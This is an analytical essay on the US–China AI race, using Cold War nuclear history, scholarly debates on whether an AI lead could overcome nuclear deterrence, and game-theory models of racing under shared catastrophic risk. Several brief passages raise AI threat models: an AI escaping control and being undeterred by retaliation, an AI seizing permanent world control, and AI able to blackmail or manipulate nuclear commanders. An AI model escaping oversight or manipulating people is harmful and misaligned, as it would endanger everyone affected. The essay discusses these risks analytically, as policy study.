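Photographs reveal less about a rival's AI programme than about its missiles. A missile silo's purpose is roughly clear from above, and each silo holds one missile, but a photograph of a data centre shows only that somebody has bought a lot of computing power. The owner may be training a new model, running a shopping assistant or renting the chips to foreign customers, and the photograph doesn't show how good the algorithms are. Once training is finished, the model is a file that its developer can copy and run wherever there are enough chips.

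AI development also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. In September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and within weeks the US government knew that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. A successful training run leaves no such trace. A developer can keep its best model private and release a weaker one, so its public releases show only a lower bound on its capabilities.

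Even test results that show an American lead may not reassure Americans. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Chinese models have trailed American ones in various evaluations throughout the past year. Americans still describe China as catching up, partly because they suspect that the tests miss something. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how big, none of them had a clear answer.

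Governments may misread accidents too. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, warns that governments may increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had trouble telling the accident from an attack.

Secrecy does not always help hide a programme. Physicists in Britain and the United States stopped publishing on nuclear fission around 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on the subject had stopped appearing in the journals, and he wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the Western allies must be working on a bomb.

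### The missile gap, 1957–1961

After the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, American intelligence expected it to deploy long-range nuclear missiles quickly. Forecasts made over the following year allowed for as many as 500 by the early 1960s. The forecasts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory on a large scale, a new intelligence estimate in September 1961 lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably about four.

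By then Kennedy had sped up US missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now faced a real missile gap, with their side behind. This was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, and after that crisis the Soviet Union kept building until it had more land-based missiles than the United States. These events fit the spiral model. The deterrence model also gets some support, because Khrushchev was using missiles he didn't have to put pressure on the West over Berlin. The Americans were right to suspect that he meant to exploit Soviet forces, although they had overestimated those forces.

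Qian's criticism of today's debate would have applied in 1957. She argues that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for usable capabilities. For example, extra power does not make up for missing chips, yet many commentators expect China to win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States.

Analysts can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 American analysts thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that always discounts its analysts' fears will eventually be surprised. The overestimate of Soviet missiles lasted four years and ended because satellites could count launchers. Nobody has an equally good way to assess a rival's AI, although verification methods may partly make up for that.

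### The German bomb

The United States and Britain started work on an atomic bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort on the scale a bomb would need, but the Allies did not know this.

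In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission investigating the work of German scientists, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. It did not even have a working reactor. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and the United States tested a bomb the following July, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the danger of a German bomb had passed.

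The others had reasons to stay. Some officials wanted more proof than one set of papers. The war against Japan was still going on, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb there. The project had also cost well over a billion dollars, and some of its leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. Most of the scientists never saw the intelligence.

The Allies were not necessarily wrong to begin. They could not have known in 1941 how little Germany would do, and waiting for proof could have been disastrous if Germany had been racing. But their experience shows that a programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone. By late 1944 officials had other reasons to build the bomb, and none of them was responsible for checking whether the original reason still held. Frontier AI has had other purposes from the start. American developers sell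 their models and compete mostly with one another, so even perfect evidence that China was not racing would not make them slow down.

### Is China racing?

Whether a rival is racing depends on what counts as a race. In a 2021 article, the military analyst Paul Scharre objected to the phrase "AI arms race". Scholars use "arms race" for a rapid competitive build-up of weapons that goes well beyond normal growth in military spending, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and at the time it made up less than one per cent of the American defence budget. His spending figures are now old, but AI is still a general-purpose technology. Scharre also worried that militaries would field unsafe systems for fear of being second, which could happen without an arms race in the strict sense. The phrase is still used. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* replays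 a recording of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race" to China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, under which a state races to AGI only if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. A country can compete hard in AI without doing that. They do not believe such a race has begun.

On the public evidence, China's government is not racing to AGI in this sense. Since August 2025, its "AI+" drive has aimed for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) faults China's industrial policy for allocating scarce AI chips inefficiently among companies. A government with one overriding AI project would probably concentrate them. VandeHei's *Inside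 China's mind on AI* (2026) finds officials preoccupied with state control as well as adoption. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

Some Chinese companies, however, are pursuing AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of its departments and become a driving force in developing AGI, and that Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on developing it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) found in November 2026 that the heads of Chinese laboratories were discussing self-improvement openly. His impression was that they take AGI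 seriously but not superintelligence. If he is right, they want a capability that could start an intelligence explosion but don't expect one to happen.

The Chinese state is financing AI companies as well as spreading chatbots through hospitals. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more, according to Enikos. By comparison, private American investors put in $285 billion in 2025 alone. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and it found no willingness in Beijing to slow down. The Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but jacquesthibs notes that it did not call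 for a slower pace.

These findings are mostly compatible. China is competing for AI leadership, and some of its companies want AGI, but nobody has produced public evidence of a state crash programme to reach AGI or superintelligence first. The evidence cannot show whether Beijing is unwilling to race or unable to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the developers' choices to industry constraints as well as to policy. A country short of advanced chips would emphasise cheap, practical AI whatever its long-term aims. If China's chip supply improved and it still put applications first, that would be better evidence of what it wants.

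In a chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) had called the race a convenient fiction for raising money and recruiting talent. Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern is that the false story could come true, because if Washington races against an imagined Chinese programme, Beijing may start a real one. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and compare them to past interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats.

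The claim is strongest when limited to superintelligence, which is the chapter's subject, so Beijing's talk of rivalry in AI generally does not refute it. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider competition, which both governments now describe in similar terms. A motive to exaggerate is also only a reason to check a claim, which may still be true. In the 1950s, the American bomber and missile industries had a motive to exaggerate the Soviet threat, but the Soviet Union was in fact building missiles.

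The reactions to one American essay show how easily such misreadings arise. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development. He wrote, as Qian quotes him, that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Americans could take this as caution with a sensible safeguard. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). In an article summarised in NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned the same weekend that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards. Someone in Beijing who wanted only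 safety could reasonably fear a plan in which America slows down while keeping China behind. An American who assumed that Amodei's good intentions were obvious would reason as Connally and Acheson did in 1949, and take Beijing's hostility as proof of ambition.

### The reply from capability

Supporters of racing can grant all this and still argue that a prudent government should prepare for what China could do rather than what it intends. Leaders change their minds, and new leaders replace them. Jervis accepts that no government can bind its successors to accept the status quo. Researchers at China's top laboratories told Mint that they trail American ones by months or more, which is not long. Beijing could decide to race next year with the engineers, data centres and models it already has.

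The argument is sound but incomplete, because Beijing can make it too. It can see that American developers are ahead and that an American president has promised to stay there. If each government judges the other by capability alone, they will race even if both want only safety. Judging by capability alone also means that no discovery about Chinese aims could ever count against the policy.

Nor does the argument show that a country in the lead must go as fast as it can. It may be able to wait and speed up only if the rival does. Suppose that it leads by ℓ months, that it would take d months to notice that the rival had begun to race and r months to reach full speed itself, and that until then the rival would gain s months of ground every month. The leader can wait safely if

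**ℓ > s × (d + r)**

Suppose a leader is eight months ahead of a rival that gains half a month every month. If the leader takes six months to notice that the rival is gaining and six more to respond, it loses six months of its lead and keeps two. If it takes twelve months to notice, it loses nine and falls a month behind. Noticing six months sooner thus preserves three months of lead. Trying to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing would also alarm Beijing less than trying to outrun them, provided it did not look like preparation for sabotage. An intelligence explosion would undermine the policy of waiting. If the rival's AI did so much of its research that the rival gained two months every month, the leader would have only four months to notice and respond.

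## What a lead in AI would buy against a nuclear-armed rival

How much a government should risk for a lead in AI depends on what it could do with one. Some writers think the leader could disarm its rivals and rule them. Others think a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons could keep its independence however good its rival's AI became. They disagree about whether AI can give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others and to keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes his test as whether the advantage is enough for "complete world domination".

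### The argument for a decisive advantage

The argument has four premises:

1. AI that can do AI research sets off an intelligence explosion.
2. During the explosion, a short lead in time becomes a wide gap in ability.
3. A wide enough gap gives the leader weapons or defences that cancel its rival's nuclear forces.
4. The leader uses them before the rival catches up or finds a countermeasure.

The conclusion needs all four premises to be true. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given that the ones above it are true, the conclusion has only a 24 per cent chance. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* likewise treats the claim that any AI could give a superpower such an advantage as a separate premise in the case for racing China.

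Bostrom explains how a short lead could become a wide gap. In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly later can be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. If ability doubles every T months and the follower is ℓ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(ℓ/T). A six-month lead means a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles once a year, but 64 if it doubles every month. Nobody has a good unit for "ability", so these numbers only illustrate how the gap can widen while the lead in months stays the same.

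In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists making a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade, and thinks a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. In his view, the leader could disarm even a nuclear power, using better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

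Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War supports only his claims about conventional battles. His evidence on missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of superiority. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state subdue others without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A *strategic monopoly* would also neutralise the deterrent, leaving rivals at the winner's mercy. They suggest that AI might do this by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, by pinpointing mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. They don't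 estimate how likely any of these is.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to KatjaGrace's summary, doubts that anyone would get so far ahead. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain most by selling them widely, and because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This objection is stronger against a company than against the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output and would need a much smaller jump. KatjaGrace adds that even extremely capable AI may not give anyone a strategic advantage if different parties control the copies. American frontier AI belongs to competing companies, so Washington would first have to take control of it.

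### Fearon's reply

James Fearon rejects the premise about nuclear forces. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he takes no position on how fast AI will improve, and he intends his argument to apply to superintelligence too.

Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, pointed out that a state once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while its own army is losing, so a bigger army or economy no longer makes conquest possible. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear weapons make an invasion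 too dangerous to attempt, and Kim Jong Un has not given them up even though America has thousands more warheads.

North Korea shows how little control an enormous lead in wealth and weapons can give over a small nuclear state. It is an imperfect example, because nobody had invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. That was partly because its artillery could shell Seoul, a vulnerability Fearon mentions, and partly because China might have come to its aid again.

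According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turn a great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Suppose one state values a disputed territory at 20 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should give up once the risk of nuclear war passes about 2 per cent. A weaker rival that values the territory at 100 and faces the same loss can accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent. Better AI would help the first state bid higher mainly by reducing its loss of 1,000, through destroying the rival's nuclear weapons or intercepting them in flight.

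Strategists call an attack that destroys an entire nuclear arsenal a *splendid first strike*. As Nikita Lalwani points out in an interview with Rodriguez, the attacker would have to find every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It would then have to hit them all at nearly the same time. Fearon counts thousands of steps that would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. An air traffic system is also complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can learn from its failures. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that no test could confirm.

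An attacker might also hack the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating those systems more strictly from outside networks and by protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. A successful hack would probably disable the rival's nuclear forces only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before those forces recovered.

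A rival could respond to a missile defence by changing its weapons. It could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. If no missile could get through, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could keep their missile submarines in inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not reach them.

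Fearon concludes that coming second in AI would not leave a nuclear state at the mercy of the leading state, so fear of this does not justify an intensive arms race or an attack on the rival's programme. He expects more harm from terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons and from propaganda that destroys trust within countries. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He offers no countermeasure to it, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller problems.

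### Combining a strike with a shield

An attacker could use both a disarming strike and a defence, which Fearon treats as alternatives. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that American missile defences would be most useful after an American first strike, when they would have to stop only the few surviving missiles. The table shows the effect for a rival with 200 weapons able to retaliate, assuming each weapon's fate is independent of the others'.

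| Chance of destroying each weapon before launch | Chance of stopping each survivor | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

A strike that destroys 99 per cent of a rival's weapons, backed by a shield that stops 90 per cent of the rest, does as well as a 99.9 per cent strike alone. An AI could therefore threaten a nuclear force without being nearly perfect at either task. But the attacker would still face an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city, and it could not be sure of the percentages. Failures are rarely independent, so one undetected flaw in the targeting software could spare a whole class of missiles. The table also excludes weapons that the rival has already hidden in the attacker's harbours.

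### Geist on finding every weapon

No strike could come close to 99 per cent unless the attacker could find the weapons. The former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller fears that sensors everywhere, and AI that analyses their data, will let states reliably detect even moving missiles and submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* quotes both her and Paul Bracken, who expects AI to combine data from many kinds of sensor into a much better picture than any one kind could give.

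Edward Geist disputes this in the 2023 book under review. His main argument concerns *sensor fusion*, which means combining readings from different instruments. A navy hunting submarines might have faint sounds from underwater microphones, radar images and magnetic readings, and it has to decide which come from the same vessel. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair their readings. With 20 objects, there are more than two quintillion. Algorithms can find the best match between two sets of readings without trying every combination, but for three or more sets nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Fearon reports Geist's argument that no computer, even a quantum one, could solve some of these problems, because the information is missing and the complexity grows too quickly.

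Historical evidence also supports Geist's view. According to Insight Turkey's review, he traces the history from SAGE, the American air defence network of the 1950s, to the hopes for "dominant battlespace knowledge" after the Gulf War. Each time, adversaries continued to hide by moving around and exploiting ambiguity. He expects AI to help them hide through what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Hendrycks and colleagues also list "fog-of-war machines" among possible superweapons, because a state could use AI-generated deceptions to disguise an attack. But a state could also use these deceptions to hide its missiles, which would protect its ability to launch a second strike.

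The mathematical argument is less conclusive than the historical one. Delivery companies plan routes every day even though finding the best route is intractable in general, because they only need a good one. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power needs an answer much closer to perfect, but it may not need to solve the general problem. During the Cold War, the US Navy often tracked Soviet missile submarines with seabed microphones and with submarines that followed them from port. Soviet leaders learned how exposed their boats were partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for them from the late 1960s. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and kept many of them in defended waters near home. This supports Fearon's view that countermeasures exist, but it also shows that a state may need years and some luck to discover that it needs them.

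### Where Fearon's case is weaker

An imperfect ability to disarm a rival could still be dangerous. Suppose better AI reduces the number of a rival's weapons expected to survive a first strike from 20 to six. Attacking would still be reckless, since six nuclear weapons could kill millions of people. But the rival's generals would see that they had lost most of their margin of safety. They might disperse their missiles, plan to launch on the first warning or let local commanders fire without further orders, each of which would make an accidental war more likely. They might also want to strike before the gap grew. Fearon agrees that mutual fear in a crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike, and recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy. Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, also holds that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remained safe.

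Fearon's argument is also weaker for Taiwan than for an invasion of either power's homeland. He allows that a lead in AI could help a state take or hold territory that its nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital. Taiwan is hard to classify because Beijing treats it as vital, whereas Washington has never promised to risk American cities for it. Fearon himself raises the possibility that China, if it had the better AI, might disable American bases and ships in the region in the first days of a war. The United States would then have to accept the loss of Taiwan or raise the risk of nuclear war to make China back down. An American lead might instead deter a landing or help defeat one, so the loss averted by a lead, which the earlier condition for racing includes, could be large in a limited war over the island.

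Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. This reasoning fits an invasion of Taiwan, since the landing force would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. It fits a blockade less well, because the exposed ships would be those trying to supply the island.

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon's reason for setting limits on what superintelligence could do is practical. If it might do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth planning,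 and racing makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power. That is a good reason to plan around known limits, but it doesn't make surprises unlikely.

The largest omission in Fearon's argument is loss of control. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents and threaten global security. His case against conquest relies on the would-be conqueror having cities to lose. An AI that escaped control would have none, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. Even if an AI seemed obedient, a leader considering a first strike would have to trust the AI's assurance that the plan would work, because the plan would be too complicated for people to check.

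### How long a lead lasts

At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combined the results of many tests into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to match scores that American ones had reached. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and it predates the models released later in the year, so the gap may have changed. Seven months is well short of the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner compares to the Gulf War. By his account, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if an intelligence explosion were fast.

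Followers can also copy a leader through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer that relies on distillation can close part of the gap cheaply, but it is unlikely to overtake the leader because it has to wait for somebody else to build the better model.

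Stealing the model itself would be more serious. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a completed automated AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. If China had fewer chips, it could run fewer copies and might not keep up. Still, his warning weakens his case for racing, because unless American developers secure their work first, moving faster may also give China better models to steal.

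A lead in manufacturing is harder to copy. Chinese engineers understand the principles of advanced chipmaking, but they still have trouble producing the best chips.

### From an invention to a working weapon

A military advantage also depends on how fast a country can turn ideas into equipment and train people to use it. Fearon argues that even if an AI had a brilliant plan for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build factories, choose among competing designs, change how units fight and settle disputes between organisations with different goals. He thinks the greatest military gains may therefore go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which depends largely on politics and government.

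The technology that won the Gulf War took a long time to field. American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, but fewer than one in ten of the bombs they dropped in 1991 was guided. A test aircraft for the American stealth fighter flew in 1977, but the fighter entered service only in 1983. In August 2023, the Pentagon promised to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had received only hundreds by the deadline. Wartime governments can move much faster. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and two years later it was making more than a million a year.

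A delay does not by itself remove a lead, since the rival will probably face similar delays when it gets the same technology. Its main effect is to give the rival time to notice and respond. Let a be the leader's head start, f the time it needs to field a weapon, n the time until the rival notices the effort and c the time the rival needs for a countermeasure. The leader's one-sided advantage then lasts for whichever is shorter,

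**a or n + c − f**

and it never begins if the second quantity is below zero. Suppose that the leader is seven months ahead and needs 36 months to build a fleet of submarine-hunting drones. The rival notices after 12 months and takes another 18 to prepare decoys and hiding places. Its countermeasure is ready six months before the fleet. For software, the result can be very different. If a hacking tool takes one month to deploy and the rival notices nothing until the attack, the leader can use the full seven months.

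Cyberattack is therefore the most plausible way for a short lead in AI to produce a sudden military advantage. Aschenbrenner lists superhuman hacking first among the things an early superintelligence might do before anyone had built new weapons. Fearon accepts that a state able to find every intrusion in its own systems and disable its enemy's communications could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had penetrated each other's systems, neither would trust its own equipment, which could make both more reluctant to start a war.

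### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted just over four years, much longer than any lead now visible in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly gained the United States less than many people expected. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. Despite the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Stalin also did not accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have prevented him from building his own bomb. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but he did not threaten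 to use atomic weapons.

The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented worse Soviet aggression. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, yet the much larger Soviet army did not invade Western Europe. Soviet forces also avoided shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin. However, no good evidence has emerged that Stalin was planning an invasion, and he had other reasons to avoid a war, since his country had just lost about 27 million people in World War II.

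America's arsenal was also much weaker than its reputation. It contained nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. A specialist team needed about two days to assemble a bomb, and few aircraft could carry one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

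The American stockpile did not pass 133 bombs until sometime between mid-1948 and mid-1949, so the United States acquired enough weapons for that plan shortly before its monopoly ended. Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave it the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet device closely copied.

A lead in AI might be easier to exploit than the American lead in atomic weapons was in the 1940s. Building an atomic arsenal took years of producing uranium and plutonium, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it has. But the leader would face a much harder opponent, since China has about 600 nuclear warheads today and the Soviet Union had none in 1948.

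Truman also chose not to use the US nuclear monopoly for conquest, though it is hard to say how much this was due to restraint and how much to weakness. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into permanent control of the world. People may refuse to risk their own country's destruction or to kill millions, but an AI with different values might have neither reservation.

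## Racing when the danger is shared

A nuclear weapon that works as designed harms its target. It harms its owner only through an accident or retaliation, so a government that guards its weapons well and never fires first can hope to avoid both. A very large attack may be an exception, because some climate scientists expect smoke from burning cities to ruin the attacker's harvests too. By contrast, AI developers might succeed in building a superintelligence but be unable to control it, and the resulting disaster would harm the winner of the race, the loser and countries that never took part.

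The Manhattan Project briefly faced a danger of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not, and later calculations showed that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said in 1959 that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than run a real risk of ending humanity. The physicists could settle the question with equations before they tested a bomb, but nobody can do that for loss of control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites another result of the 2023 survey of AI experts, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

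### An example with two states

An example puts Compton's comparison into numbers. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A state that races alone wins 10, and its rival loses 10. If both hold back, each gets 5. If both race, each gets 0. Racing also brings a chance of ruin, in which each state loses D and there is no prize. That chance is 0.1 if one state races and 0.2 if both do. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

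| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | −9 − 0.1D |
| **Race** | 9 − 0.1D | −0.2D |

If the rival holds back, the state should do the same as long as its payoff from holding back, 5, is at least the 9 − 0.1D it would get from racing, which means a D of 40 or more. If the rival races, the state should race only while D is below 90. When D is below 40, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. When D is above 90, each holds back whatever the other does. Between 40 and 90, each wants to match the other, as in the stag hunt, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Losing the race costs 10, so a state is in this middle range if it considers ruin four to nine times as bad as defeat.

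In the middle range, the choice depends on trust. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below (D − 40)/50. This threshold is 20 per cent when D is 50 and 80 per cent when D is 80, so a state that takes the danger more seriously needs less trust in its rival to justify holding back.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

The upper limit of 90 exists only because the second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of ruin stays at 0.1 however many states race. Against a racing rival, a state then gets −0.1D if it races and −9 − 0.1D if it holds back. D cancels, so the state races even if ruin means extinction. This corresponds to Δr = 0 in the earlier condition for racing.

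Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this *cancellation effect*. Two states race to deploy AGI of value V. Deploying it costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. The follower gets a share S of the value, and both states lose D if the AGI is unsafe. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

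The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π. But the leader's payoff is positive only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, where each state rushes to deploy although it expects a net loss from doing so.

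If V is 50, I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 1,000, the leader expects −65 and the follower −100, while both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Raising D to 10,000 lowers both payoffs by 900, so the leader's advantage stays at 35. It also raises the upper end of the suicide region from a V of about 122 to about 1,122. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the condition under which the region exists, which is that D must exceed I·S/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), where S is the follower's share of the value. When the winner takes everything, any expected damage is enough. If the follower kept 30 per cent of the value in this example, D would have to exceed 75.

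Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack survives and gets a payoff of 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of a successful first strike exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. A more destructive war raises this threshold, and an enemy's secure second-strike capability raises it further by bringing π close to zero. Deterrence therefore relies on a safe alternative to attacking, which a state facing a determined AI rival may not have.

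The same cancellation appears in the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published at RAND. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays only if

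**(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > c**

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss c is below 16, while both shared caution and a race are stable if c is above it. But a country whose rival accelerates suffers c whether or not it accelerates too, so caution is never the better reply to a rival's acceleration, however large c is.

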